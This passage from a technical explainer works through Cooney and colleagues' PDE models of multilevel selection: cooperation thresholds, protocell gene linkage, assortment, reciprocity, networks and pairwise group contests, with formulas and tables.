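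An all-cooperator group earns more than an all-defector group in a prisoner's dilemma, so x = 1 is closer to the peak than x = 0 is, and x* must be above 1/2. As x* falls towards 1/2, the point 2x* − 1 falls towards zero. Cooperation therefore almost disappears in games where groups do best with nearly equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. The next table shows this for b = 4 and c = 1, where x* = (b − c)/(−2d) once d is below −1.5. (Cooney and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, which would make the best mix negative.)

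| d | Best mix x* | Payoff at the best mix | Payoff of an all-cooperator group | Cooperators as λ grows without limit | Threshold λ* for a uniform start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 100% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100% | 1.7 |
| −2 | 75% | 1.125 | 1 | 50% | 3 |
| −2.5 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 20% | 7 |
| −2.9 | 52% | 0.78 | 0.1 | 3% | 39 |

At d = −2.9, a group with 52% cooperators earns almost eight times as much as an all-cooperator group. Even so, arbitrarily strong competition between groups leaves only 3% cooperators and an average payoff of 0.1.

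### Why the best groups do not take over

A group at the best mix does not stay there. In the game with d = −2, a group with x = 3/4 loses cooperators at a rate of 0.47 per unit of time, and so do its copies. A larger λ makes these groups copy themselves faster but doesn't slow their shift towards defection. Groups can arrive at x = 3/4 only from higher x. In the long run, groups at every mixture descend from groups that started very close to full cooperation and spent most of their history there, earning G(1).

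Following one such lineage shows where the population gathers. In time t, an all-cooperator group multiplies by e^(λt), since G(1) = 1. A lineage that starts near x = 1 and slides down to x in the same time multiplies by that amount and also by the factor

[9x/(1 + 2x)²]^λ

At λ = 30, this factor is 10 at x = 3/4, 34 at x = 1/2 and 1 at x = 1/4. The lineage gains on all-cooperator groups while it earns more than 1, which it does for every x between 1 and 1/2. Its lead therefore keeps growing after it passes the best mix and is largest at x = 1/2. Below that point, it earns less than 1 and its lead shrinks. As λ increases, the factor peaks more sharply and groups gather more tightly around x = 1/2.

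The gain is also limited, as it was in the game with d = −1.5, because no lineage here can gain more than a factor of 1.125^λ over an all-cooperator group. So for every λ and every starting population, the total payoff accumulated beyond 1 per unit of time never exceeds ln 1.125, or about 0.118. For example, if every group starts at the best mix, the average payoff is 1.125 at first. The share of cooperators then falls equally in all the groups, and the payoff drops below 1 after about half a unit of time. Cooney and colleagues use the general form of this bound to prove that the average payoff over a long time can't exceed G(1).

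For other group payoff functions, *Long-Time Behavior* gives the lead of a lineage as e^(λh(x)), with

h(x) = ∫ₓ¹ [G(s) − G(1)] / [s(1 − s)π(s)] ds

This is the total payoff above G(1) that a lineage accumulates on its way from full cooperation to x. As λ grows, the population concentrates where h is largest. Inside the interval, h can peak only where G crosses G(1) from below as x increases. If G is a parabola, it crosses this way at most once below x = 1, but other functions can do so several times.

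The population can then end up with more cooperation than is best for groups. Suppose that defectors have a constant advantage of 1 and that the group payoff is

G(x) = 6 + 25(1 − x)(x − 0.4)(0.6 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak of 6.13 at x = 0.49, dips to 5.58 at x = 0.84 and climbs back to 6 at x = 1. A lineage that leaves full cooperation must first cross the dip, where it loses more than it can regain at the peak. When it reaches x = 0.4, it is still behind all-cooperator groups by a factor of about e^λ. A population that starts with θ above 1 therefore concentrates at full cooperation as λ grows, although a group with 49% cooperators would earn more.

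### How much effort should cooperators make?

So far the contribution of a cooperator has been fixed. Cooney and colleagues also study a game in which it can vary. A player who makes effort e, with a partner who makes effort e′, earns

e′(a − e)

where a is a positive constant. Players gain from their partner's effort and lose by their own. If everyone in a group makes effort e, each earns e(a − e), which is highest at e = a/2. Within a single group, selection always favours the lower effort.

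Suppose that cooperators make effort e_C and defectors a smaller effort e_D. The payoff of a group then depends only on the average effort m of its members and equals m(a − m). The quantities that decide the long-run outcome are

G(1) = e_C(a − e_C)

π(1) = e_C(e_C − e_D)

λ* = θe_C/(a − e_C − e_D)

Raising the cooperators' effort from a low level increases what an all-cooperator group earns, but it also increases what a defector gains in such a group, and it raises the threshold. Above the threshold, the long-run average payoff is

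e_C[a + (θ/λ)e_D − (1 + θ/λ)e_C]

If defectors make no effort, this is highest at

e_C = a/[2(1 + θ/λ)]

which is always below the group optimum of a/2. Cooney and colleagues call it a second-best effort, a term from economics for the best that is possible under a constraint that nobody can remove. (With e_D exactly zero, P equals S and the game is on the edge of being a prisoner's dilemma. The formula is the limit as e_D approaches zero.)

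When a = 10 and θ = λ, the group optimum is an effort of 5, which would give every member 25. But cooperators who make this effort survive only if λ is greater than θ, so they die out and the payoff falls to 0. The second-best effort is 2.5. Each member of an all-cooperator group then earns 18.75, and the population, which still contains defectors, averages 12.5. The table gives results for other values of λ, with a = 10, θ = 1 and no effort from defectors.

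| λ | Second-best effort | Average payoff with the second-best effort | Average payoff with an effort of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 18.75 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 22.5 | 22.2 |
| 99 | 4.95 | 24.75 | 24.75 |

With the second-best effort, the population earns a share λ/(λ + θ) of the optimum. Choosing too high an effort lowers the payoff a lot when λ is small and very little when it is large. An effort above 5 is wasteful at any λ. If cooperators make an effort of 7, the best group is a mixture, and as λ grows the population concentrates at an average effort of 3. It then earns 21, the same as if cooperators made an effort of 3.

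Higher effort by defectors helps because it reduces the gap between the two types. With a = 10 and θ = λ, raising e_D from 0 to 1 increases the second-best effort from 2.5 to 2.75 and the average payoff from 12.5 to about 15.1.

These formulas compare populations with different fixed efforts, and they don't show that selection would find the second-best effort. A further theorem in *Long-Time Behavior* partly addresses this by covering populations with several types of group, where each type plays its own game and passes it on to its daughter groups. In the long run, the type with the largest λG(1) − θπ(1) takes over, as long as cooperation persists in it. If the types differ only in how much effort their cooperators make, and all start with the same θ, the type whose payoff is closest to the second-best payoff takes over. But the theorem assumes that effort never changes within a type. If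 a cooperator could have offspring that make slightly less effort, these offspring would spread inside their own group, as defectors do.

### Fast and slow genes in early cells

*A PDE Model for Protocell Evolution and the Origin of Chromosomes* applies the same theory to an old problem about the origin of life. Early genes copied themselves with many errors, so a long genome could not have lasted without an enzyme to correct the errors. But a gene for such an enzyme would have been long too. This problem, called Eigen's paradox, suggests that early cells relied on several short genes that copied themselves separately. These genes had to work together while competing to be copied.

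The model has two genes inside each protocell. The fast gene copies itself at rate 1 + s and the slow gene at rate 1, so the fast gene corresponds to a defector, with a constant advantage of s. If x is the fraction of slow genes, the protocell reproduces at a rate set by

G(x) = x(1 − ηx)

The parameter η, between 0 and 1, measures how much the cell needs both genes. At η = 0, more slow genes are always better. Above η = 1/2, the best cell contains both genes, with a slow fraction of 1/(2η). At η = 1, the best cell has equal numbers of the two, and a cell with only one kind reproduces no faster than the baseline.

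The threshold is sθ/(1 − η), which grows without limit as η approaches 1, so the two genes can't coexist at η = 1, however strong the competition between cells. When η is between 1/2 and 1, the population concentrates at a fraction of 1/η − 1 slow genes as λ grows. With η = 2/3, the best cell has 75% slow genes but the population concentrates at 50%, as in the synergy game with d = −2.

Coexistence can also fail when the best mix is uneven. The paper gives two other payoff functions for which it fails, x²(1 − x) and x(1 − x)², which are highest at x = 2/3 and x = 1/3. In all three cases, cells with only slow genes do no better than cells with only fast genes, which rules out lasting cooperation at any λ.

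The paper then joins one fast and one slow gene into a dimer, a molecule that acts as a very simple chromosome. The dimer is copied more slowly than either gene, because copying it takes as long as copying both genes in turn. With s = 1, the fast gene's rate is 2, the slow gene's is 1 and the dimer's is 2/3. Inside a cell, the dimer therefore does even worse against the fast gene than the slow gene does.

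But a cell full of dimers always has the two genes in equal numbers. In cells that contain only fast genes and dimers, the group payoff rises with the fraction of dimers for every η, so cells made up entirely of dimers, the cooperators in this game, do best. The threshold is 4(b_F − b_D)θ/(2 − η), where b_F and b_D are the copying rates of the fast gene and the dimer, and it stays finite even at η = 1. The table compares the two arrangements for s = 1 and θ = 1.

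| η | Highest possible payoff | Threshold, separate genes | Payoff limit as λ grows, separate genes | Threshold, dimers | Payoff limit as λ grows, dimers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.375 |
| 0.67 | 0.375 | 3 | 0.333 | 4 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.278 | 10 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.25 | none | 0 | 5.3 | 0.25 |

At η = 1, dimers allow the population to approach the highest payoff any cell can have. Below η = 2/3, separate genes do better at every λ, because all-slow cells reproduce faster than all-dimer cells and slow genes face a smaller disadvantage. Between these values, which does better can depend on λ. At η = 0.7, for example, separate genes give the higher average payoff until λ reaches about 13, and dimers do better beyond that.

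The exact results cover cells with two kinds of molecule at a time. For cells with fast genes, slow genes and dimers together, the paper relies on simulations, in which dimers also helped the two genes to coexist. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had earlier proposed a different benefit of linking genes. In a cell with few copies of each gene, a daughter cell may by chance receive no copies of one gene. Linking the genes in a chromosome prevents this. In the new model, linking also benefits cells with many copies, where chance matters little and the fast gene would otherwise take over.

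### Is the limit a fact about selection?

The ceiling at G(1) follows from the equation for any starting population and any smooth π and G that fit the prisoner's dilemma pattern. It also holds outside the prisoner's dilemma. In the hawk–dove game, where T > R > S > P, cooperators do better than defectors when they are rare, and a single group settles at a mixture of the two. With T = 5, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0, the group settles at half cooperators, with an average payoff of 2.5. Strong competition between groups raises the average payoff towards 3, the payoff of an all-cooperator group, but not to the 3.06 that a group with 7/8 cooperators would have.

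The ceiling applies in the long run, and the best groups can do well for some time before then. In the synergy game with d = −2, a uniform initial distribution and a very large λ, groups near x = 3/4 take over almost at once, and the average payoff comes close to 1.125. By t = 0.7, the most common groups have about 60% cooperators and earn 1.08, and by t = 1.7 they have 51% and earn 1.01. If selection within groups is as weak as w_I = 0.001, these times are 700 and 1,700 generations, and conditions in a real population may change sooner than that. Without any selection within groups, the best mix would take over permanently.

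The ceiling also depends on the rule that a group containing both types can only lose cooperators. Groups in the equation are so large that chance plays no part, and they copy themselves exactly. José Fontanari and Maurizio Serva studied the protocell problem at η = 1 with an equation that includes genetic drift and migration, and found that the two genes can coexist for some strengths of selection, drift and migration. At η = 1, every mixed cell has a higher payoff than a cell with only one gene, so lasting coexistence keeps the average payoff above G(1). The deterministic equation rules out this outcome.

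Models that follow the random division of individual cells give a similar result. Coexistence is easiest when cells have an intermediate number of genes. With few genes, cells often lose one kind by chance, and with many, the fast gene takes over as it does in the deterministic equation. At intermediate numbers, random division produces some daughter cells with a better mix than their parent, and competition between cells can favour them.

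The shadow of lower-level selection is therefore best read as a long-run limit for large groups that copy themselves faithfully, not as a limit on multilevel selection in general. A later section covers whether the limit also holds when groups compete in pairs.

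## How do assortment, reciprocity and networks inside groups change the threshold?

The models so far assume that every member of a group plays equally often against every other member. In many populations, individuals meet their own kind more often than they would by chance, remember who has cheated, or deal with only a few neighbours. Biologists have long studied how these patterns can help cooperation survive in a single group. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation in a Model of Multilevel Selection* (Cooney, 2020) adds them to the equation for two levels of selection, and Cooney and colleagues compared their effects.

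Assortment, reciprocity and networks inside groups change what cooperators and defectors earn at each x, so they change π(x) and G(x) but not the rest of the equation. If defectors still have the advantage in every group, the threshold is still θπ(1)/[G(1) − G(0)], and the long-run average payoff above it is still G(1) − θπ(1)/λ. Any of these mechanisms lowers the threshold if it reduces what a lone defector gains among cooperators or increases the lead of all-cooperator groups over all-defector groups. The shape of G between x = 0 and x = 1 affects which groups are common, especially when λ is large.

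### Assortment

Suppose that in each interaction a player meets someone of its own type with probability r, and a random member of the group with probability 1 − r. This could happen because relatives, who tend to behave alike, live close together. A cooperator then meets cooperators a fraction r + (1 − r)x of the time, and a defector meets them a fraction (1 − r)x of the time. In the donation game, the payoffs are

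π_C(x) = b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

π_D(x) = b(1 − r)x

Subtracting gives the defector's advantage:

π(x) = c − br

A defector still avoids the cost c, but it meets fewer cooperators than a cooperator does, so it receives br less in benefits. The group payoff is still (b − c)x because each cooperator incurs the cost c and gives b to someone in the group.

Cooperation persists when λ(b − c) > θ(c − br). Collecting the terms in b and c gives b(λ + θr) > c(λ + θ), or

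b/c > 1 + (1 − r)θ/(λ + θr)

With r = 0.25 and θ = λ, the benefit must exceed 1.6 times the cost when assortment and competition between groups act together. It must exceed 2 times the cost with competition between groups alone, and 4 times the cost with assortment in a single group, where the condition is br > c.

Assortment lowers the threshold because it slows the decline of cooperation inside groups. With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.25, π(x) is 0.25 instead of 1. A group that starts with 99% cooperators then takes 18.4 units of time to fall to one half, instead of 4.6, and its lineage keeps multiplying in the meantime. For a uniform start, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.125. At λ = 1, the steady-state share of cooperators rises from 50% to 87.5%. (Cooney and colleagues write in one passage that assortment increases the individual incentive to defect, but their table of effects and the derivation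 above both give a decrease.)

### Concern for others and reciprocity

Concern for others' payoffs has a similar effect. Suppose that an individual gives weight 1/(1 + F) to its own payoff and F/(1 + F) to its partner's, with F between 0 and 1. A lone defector among cooperators then scores (b − Fc)/(1 + F), while the cooperators score b − c. The difference is

π(1) = (c − Fb)/(1 + F)

This is the assortment formula with F in place of r, divided by 1 + F. The group payoff doesn't change, so concern lowers the threshold slightly more than the same amount of assortment.

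Under indirect reciprocity, individuals act on each other's reputations. A cooperator recognises a defector with probability q and refuses to help it. In the donation game, this gives

π_C(x) = (b − c)x − (1 − q)c(1 − x)

π_D(x) = (1 − q)bx

π(x) = (1 − q)c − q(b − c)x

At x = 1 the defector's advantage is c − qb, and an all-cooperator group still earns b − c, so the threshold is the same as for assortment, with q in place of r. But the advantage π(x) now falls as x rises, because defectors lose more help when there are more cooperators. In a group of mostly defectors, the advantage is close to (1 − q)c, which is positive however large the benefit.

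Under direct reciprocity, the same two players meet repeatedly, and after each round they meet again with probability δ. Cooperators play tit-for-tat: they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Two cooperators play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so each earns (b − c)/(1 − δ). A defector who meets a cooperator earns b once and nothing afterwards. This gives

π(1) = b − (b − c)/(1 − δ) = (c − δb)/(1 − δ)

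G(1) − G(0) = (b − c)/(1 − δ)

The factor 1/(1 − δ) cancels, leaving the threshold θ(c − δb)/(b − c), which is again the assortment formula. Cooney shows that if payoffs are measured per round instead of over the whole game, the two kinds of reciprocity have the same long-run behaviour when q = δ.

### Networks

Cooney and colleagues also place the members of each group on a random network. Everyone has exactly k neighbours, with k at least 3, and plays only with them. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak had earlier worked out how x changes inside one such group under several rules for who replaces whom:

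- **Death–birth:** a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their payoffs.
- **Birth–death:** an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its payoff, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour.
- **Imitation:** a random individual keeps its own behaviour or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to payoff.

In the donation game, the group payoff on a network is still (b − c)x, so networks change the threshold only through π(1). The next table gives the published threshold for each rule. Its last column gives an example with θ = λ, r = F = q = δ = 0.25 and k = 4.

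| Rule | π(1) | b/c needed in a single group | b/c needed when groups compete | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | c | impossible | 1 + θ/λ | 2 |
| Assortment | c − rb | 1/r | 1 + (1 − r)θ/(λ + rθ) | 1.6 |
| Concern for others | (c − Fb)/(1 + F) | 1/F | 1 + (1 − F)θ/[(1 + F)λ + Fθ] | 1.5 |
| Indirect reciprocity | c − qb | 1/q | 1 + (1 − q)θ/(λ + qθ) | 1.6 |
| Direct reciprocity | (c − δb)/(1 − δ) | 1/δ | 1 + (1 − δ)θ/(λ + δθ) | 1.6 |
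| Death–birth network | k(kc − b)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] | k | 1 + k(k − 1)θ/[(k + 1)(k − 2)λ + kθ] | 1.86 |
| Birth–death network | kc/(k − 2) | impossible | 1 + kθ/[(k − 2)λ] | 3 |
| Imitation network | k[(k + 2)c − b]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] | k + 2 | 1 + k(k + 1)θ/[(k + 3)(k − 2)λ + kθ] | 2.11 |

(The main table and the appendix of Cooney and colleagues disagree on two of these formulas. The derivations above support the main table for assortment and the appendix for direct reciprocity.)

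In the example, a death–birth network with four neighbours needs the same ratio in a single group as assortment or reciprocity, which is 4. When groups compete, it does less well than either. We can see why by rewriting its formula as

π(1) = {k²/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]} × (c − b/k)

The last factor, c − b/k, is the defector's advantage under assortment with r = 1/k. Offspring settle next to their parents, so assortment is stronger when each individual has fewer neighbours. The factor in front multiplies the speed of selection inside the group by 2.25 at k = 3, 1.6 at k = 4 and 1.1 at k = 10.

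In a single group, only the sign of c − b/k determines which type wins, so the speed is irrelevant and the sparsest networks are best. When groups compete, faster selection leaves cooperative lineages less time to multiply. The network reduces the defector's advantage below c only if k(b − c) > 2c. At the threshold without a network, (b − c)/c equals θ/λ, so the condition becomes

k > 2λ/θ

When λ is large compared with θ, cooperation can persist in games where the benefit barely exceeds the cost. The extra assortment helps little in those games, and the extra speed outweighs it in imitation networks unless k, the number of neighbours, is more than 6λ/θ. Birth–death networks never lower the threshold, because their formula includes the extra speed but no assortment.

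The second column of the next table gives the published result for death–birth networks when λ = 2θ. The best network has an intermediate number of neighbours, 7 or 8, and a network with 3 neighbours is worse than no network.

| Neighbours | b/c needed, published formula | b/c needed, same birth rate for every k |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.55 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.44 |
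| No network | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The last column shows that this reversal depends on how one measures time. The equation for networks comes from work on single groups, where one can leave out a constant factor that depends on k, because it changes only the speed. That is no longer harmless when λ compares the speeds of two processes. In a sparse network, individuals of the same type sit together, and a cooperator and a defector are neighbours only (k − 2)/(k − 1) times as often as in a mixed group. Fewer births therefore change x. If individuals die and reproduce equally often at every k, and payoffs are averages over neighbours, the same approximation for death–birth networks gives

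π(1) = [(k − 2)/(k − 1)] × (c − b/k)

The factor in front is now below 1, so every network with death–birth updating lowers the threshold, and the sparsest lowers it most. Networks with birth–death updating also lower it, because their π(1) becomes (k − 2)c/(k − 1).

The published formulas therefore hold λ fixed relative to a time scale that differs for each k. Cooney and colleagues say that a rigorous derivation may require carefully analyzing the relative rates of selection at the two levels. The network equation also assumes weak selection among individuals. The claim that sparse networks can hurt cooperation when groups compete is thus much less secure than the results for assortment and reciprocity, which don't need the weak-selection assumption.

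### When a rule changes the game

Enough assortment or reciprocity makes π(x) negative in some groups, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The synergy game with b = 4, c = 1 and d = −2, where groups earn the most when three-quarters of their members cooperate, can change in two ways.

With assortment, the defector's advantage in this game is (1 − r)(1 + 2x) − r. At r = 0.6 this is 0.8x − 0.2, so cooperators do better when their share of the group, x, is below 1/4, and defectors do better when it is above. Every group that contains both types therefore settles at x = 1/4. At this r the game is effectively Hawk–Dove, with T > R > S > P.

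With indirect reciprocity, the defector's advantage is (1 − q) + (2 − 3q)x. At q = 0.8 this is 0.2 − 0.4x, so defectors do better when less than half the group cooperates, and cooperators do better when more than half does. Groups therefore move to full defection if they start below one half and to full cooperation if they start above it. This is a Stag Hunt (R > T > P > S), in which a player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects.

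Assortment gives even a rare cooperator more cooperative partners, while reciprocity, by refusing help to defectors, saves it part of its costs but gives it no new partners. In the donation game, the defector's payoff advantage under assortment, π(x) = c − br, doesn't depend on x, so the game never becomes a Hawk–Dove game, and cooperators win in every group as soon as br > c. Death–birth networks can also produce a Hawk–Dove game. But Cooney shows that in games where mixed groups earn the most, these networks can never make a group of cooperators safe from defectors.

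In both games, π(x) is zero at the interior equilibrium x_eq, a mixture between 0 and 1. Cooney and Mori split the interval at x_eq and compare how fast the groups on each side multiply. No group crosses x_eq, so the groups on each side behave like a separate population that competes with the other only through group copying.

**Hawk–Dove.** Groups below x_eq gain cooperators until they reach it, so their lineages eventually multiply at rate λG(x_eq). Groups above x_eq lose cooperators until they reach it. If we stretch the interval from x_eq to 1 to full length, this upper part is a prisoner's dilemma in which the groups at the bottom earn G(x_eq) instead of G(0). By the growth-rate argument for the prisoner's dilemma, it grows at λG(1) − θπ(1) or λG(x_eq), whichever is larger. Competition between groups therefore raises cooperation above x_eq only if

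λ > θπ(1)/[G(1) − G(x_eq)]

If λ is below this threshold, the whole population concentrates at x_eq. If λ is above it, and the starting population has a single positive θ with a positive, finite Hölder constant, the population converges to a steady-state density with no groups below x_eq. The average payoff at steady state is G(1) − θπ(1)/λ, the same formula as in the prisoner's dilemma.

For the game with r = 0.6, the group payoff is 1.8x − 0.8x², so G(1/4) = 0.4 and G(1) = 1, while π(1) = 0.6. With a uniform start, the threshold is λ = 0.6/0.6 = 1. At λ = 0.5, the two growth rates, λG(1) − π(1) and λG(1/4), are −0.1 and 0.2, so every group ends at 25% cooperators and earns 0.4. At λ = 2, they are 1.4 and 0.8, and the average payoff rises to 0.7.

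For starting populations with two exponents, θ₁ and a larger θ₂, Cooney and Mori prove that the population gathers at x_eq if λ is below the threshold for θ₁, and that cooperation keeps returning above x_eq if λ is above the threshold for θ₂. Their theorems don't cover values of λ between the two thresholds.

In a Stag Hunt, groups above x_eq move towards full cooperation, so their lineages multiply at rate λG(1) in the long run. Because these groups stay at x = 1, the θπ(1) term disappears and it doesn't matter how few groups start near full cooperation. Lineages below x_eq can sustain a rate of at most λG(x_eq), which is lower. Full cooperation therefore takes over for any λ above zero, provided that some groups start above x_eq. In the example with q = 0.8, lineages above x_eq multiply at rate λ and those below at no more than 0.4λ.

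Cooney first proved this in 2019 for two-player games, where the group payoff rises steadily above x_eq. Cooney and Mori assume only that G(0) < G(x_eq) < G(1), so the payoff may dip in between.

This result also changes how to read the single-group thresholds in the table of rules. Under assortment, cooperators take over a group from any starting mixture if b/c is above 1/r, but under reciprocity, b/c above 1/q or 1/δ is enough only if cooperators start above x_eq. Even weak competition between groups removes that restriction for the population as a whole, because the few groups that start above x_eq eventually replace the rest.

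### Do these rules remove the shadow of lower-level selection?

In the game with b = 4, c = 1 and d = −2, without assortment, strong competition between groups leaves only 50% cooperators, although the groups with the highest average payoff have 75%. The next table shows the effect of assortment, starting from a uniform initial distribution.

| r | What happens inside a group | Best mix for the group | Threshold for λ | Cooperators as λ grows without limit |
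|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defectors take over | 75% | 3 | 50% |
| 0.25 | Defectors take over | 83% | 2 | 67% |
| 0.4 | Defectors take over | 92% | 1.4 | 83% |
| 0.6 | Settles at 25% cooperators | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | Cooperators take over | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The group payoff under assortment is a weighted average of the original curve, 3x − 2x², and the straight line x, with weight r on the line. The peak of this average reaches x = 1 at r = 0.5, and for r of 0.5 or more, strong competition between groups leads to full cooperation. The threshold stays at 1 from r = 0.5 to r = 0.75 because assortment reduces π(1) and the gap between G(1) and G(x_eq) in the same proportion.

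Assortment closes the gap between the best groups and the most common ones by lowering what the best groups earn. It reduces pairings between a cooperator and a defector, which are the most productive pairings in this game. The highest possible group payoff falls from 1.125 at r = 0 to 1.04 at r = 0.25 and to 1 from r = 0.5 onwards. (Cooney states that it rises with r, but the formula for this maximum gives a decrease.) With or without assortment, an all-cooperator group earns 1, so the average payoff approaches 1 as λ grows.

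Indirect reciprocity has the same effect with less intervention, as the peak of G(x) reaches full cooperation (x = 1) at q = 1/3. A network with three neighbours gives G(x) = 2x − x², which also peaks at x = 1. Direct reciprocity raises the total payoff of an all-cooperator group only because the players have more rounds in which to earn.

These rules can therefore improve the outcome substantially at moderate λ, where the θπ(1)/λ term is large, but they add almost nothing when λ is very large. At λ = 4, for example, assortment of 0.25 raises the average payoff in this game from 0.25 to 0.5.

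### Groups that play different games

Growth rates also determine the outcome when groups play different games, which is how Cooney and Mori prove the theorem that the previous section applied to cooperators' effort. Each type of group has its own long-run growth rate:

- For a prisoner's dilemma, it is the larger of λG(0) and λG(1) − θπ(1).
- For a Hawk–Dove game, it is the larger of λG(x_eq) and λG(1) − θπ(1).
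- For a Stag Hunt in which some groups start above x_eq, it is λG(1).

The type with the largest rate takes over, however rare it is at first. A type whose starting population has two exponents has a slowest and a fastest possible rate. In that case, the theorem guarantees that a type takes over only when its slowest rate exceeds the fastest rate of every other type.

A rule such as assortment can spread through a population. Take the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 0.3, and suppose one group in a million assorts with r = 0.25 while the others don't assort at all. Both types of group start with a uniform distribution of cooperator shares. Cooperation dies out in the ordinary groups because their threshold of 0.5 is above λ, so their growth rate is 0. The assorting groups have a threshold of 0.125 and grow at 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. They make up half the population after about 43 units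 of time and then take over, and the share of cooperators settles at 58%.

The winning type need not be the one whose all-cooperator groups earn the most. Suppose some groups play a donation game with b = 6 and c = 3, and others play one with b = 3 and c = 1. Groups of cooperators earn 3 in the first game and 2 in the second, but defectors also gain more in the first. With θ = 1 for both types, the growth rates are 3λ − 3 and 2λ − 1 when cooperation persists in both. The first game takes over only if λ is above 2. If cooperation dies out in every type and all-defector groups earn the same in each, the growth rates are equal and the theorem does not determine which type wins.

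These results assume that a group's rule never changes and that all its members follow it. In the example, the assorting groups win partly because no individual inside them can switch to mixing at random. Enforcing these rules also doesn't lower the enforcer's payoff. A cooperator who refuses to help a defector saves the cost c, whereas altruistic punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff, which gives individuals a new reason to leave punishment to others.

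## What changes when groups compete in pairs?

In the basic model, a group copies itself at a rate that depends only on its own payoff, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen group. Anthropologists who model cultural evolution often assume instead that two groups meet and the winner replaces the loser. Alexiou and Cooney build this assumption into the equation for two levels of selection.

Each group enters contests at rate Λ against randomly chosen opponents. A group with cooperator fraction x beats a group with fraction y with probability ρ(x, y), so ρ(y, x) = 1 − ρ(x, y). The winner makes an exact copy of itself, which replaces the loser. Competition inside groups stays the same. The equation becomes

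∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x[x(1 − x)π(x)u] + λu[2∫₀¹ρ(x, y)u(t, y)dy − 1]

with λ = Λ/w_I. The last bracket is the share of contests that a group wins minus the share that it loses, so it always lies between −1 and 1. λ now measures only how often groups compete. How much payoffs matter in a contest is part of ρ, whereas in the basic model λ combined the two.

When groups compete in pairs, one group's advantage over another depends on the opponents they face. Suppose groups play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and the chance of winning a contest follows an S-shaped curve in the payoff difference (the Fermi rule below, with s = 1). Against all-defector groups, a group with 90% cooperators wins 97% of its contests and a group with 80% wins 96%. Against groups with 85% cooperators, they win 55% and 45%. In the basic model, the 90% group would outgrow the 80% group by the same amount in both populations.

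### The threshold

Suppose that almost every group contains only defectors. A nearly all-cooperator group then wins a share ρ(1, 0) of its contests, and its lineage multiplies at rate λ[ρ(1, 0) − ρ(0, 1)]. As in the basic model, the share of starting groups that are still cooperative falls at rate θπ(1). Cooperation should therefore persist when λ exceeds

λ* = θπ(1)/[ρ(1, 0) − ρ(0, 1)]

In a steady state, the same two rates must balance near x = 1. The average chance that a group from the steady state beats an all-cooperator group is then

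1/2 − θπ(1)/(2λ)

(An appendix to Alexiou and Cooney's preprint omits the 2 in the last term.) At the threshold, this chance equals ρ(0, 1), an all-defector group's chance, and at twice the threshold it is halfway between ρ(0, 1) and one half.

Since no group can win more than all its contests, λ* can never be lower than θπ(1). In the basic model, a large enough benefit makes cooperation persist at any λ above zero, but when groups compete in pairs, no benefit is large enough in the donation game if λ is below θc. For example, with c = 1, θ = 1 and the Fermi rule with s = 1, the benefit must exceed 1.55 at λ = 2 and 2.5 at λ = 1.1. At λ = 1, no benefit is enough.

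### Who wins a contest?

Alexiou and Cooney discuss five victory functions. The next table applies them to the game in their simulations, which has T = 3.5, R = 1.5, P = 1 and S = 0. For this game, π(x) = 1 + x and G(x) = 1 + 1.5x − x², so groups earn the most when 75% of their members are cooperators. G_max and G_min are the highest and lowest payoffs that a group of any composition could earn.

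| What decides the contest | ρ(x, y) | Chance that all cooperators beat all defectors | λ* for a uniform start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators | ½[1 + x − y] | 100% | 2 |
| Payoff difference relative to the full range | ½[1 + (G(x) − G(y))/(G_max − G_min)] | 94% | 2.25 |
| Fermi rule, s = 1 | ½[1 + tanh(s(G(x) − G(y)))] | 73% | 4.3 |
| Payoff difference relative to the two contestants' payoffs | ½[1 + (G(x) − G(y))/(G(x) + G(y))] | 60% | 10 |
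| Tullock contest | A(x)/[A(x) + A(y)], with A(x) = (G(x) − G_min)^(1/a) | 100% | 2 |

In economics, the Tullock contest describes rivals who spend effort to win a prize. Here, a group's chance of winning is proportional to a power of its strength, which is the amount by which its payoff exceeds the worst possible one. The smaller a is, the more a given lead in strength counts. All-defector groups have the worst possible payoff in this game, so their strength is zero and they always lose to all-cooperator groups, whatever a is.

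The fourth function uses absolute values in its denominator if payoffs can be negative. Unlike the other functions, it gives different odds when the same constant is added to every payoff. Subtracting 1 from all four payoffs gives an all-defector group a payoff of zero, so it loses every contest against an all-cooperator group, and the threshold falls from 10 to 2.

The basic model returns whenever the chance of winning depends on a simple difference:

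ρ(x, y) = ½[1 + g(x) − g(y)]

The equation is then the basic one with g in place of G throughout. The first two functions in the table have this form, so all the theorems of the earlier sections apply to them. The Fermi rule comes close to this form when s is small, because tanh is nearly linear near zero. The basic equation then holds approximately, with λs in place of λ.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

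For other victory functions, leaving out the average payoff does not make the equation linear, because a group's growth rate still depends on its opponents. Alexiou and Cooney guess how the population changes over time and treat the guessed population as the opponents, which makes the equation linear. Its solution becomes the next guess, and the process repeats. Over a short enough time interval, each repetition brings any two guesses closer together, so the guesses converge on a single solution. The same argument can then be applied from the end of that interval.

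This proves that the equation has exactly one solution for each starting population if π and ρ are smooth. The Tullock contest in the table does not satisfy this condition, because its formula gives 0/0 when two all-defector groups compete.

Two results about the long run are also proved. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation dies out if

λ × (the largest value of ρ(x, y) − ρ(y, x)) < θπ(1)

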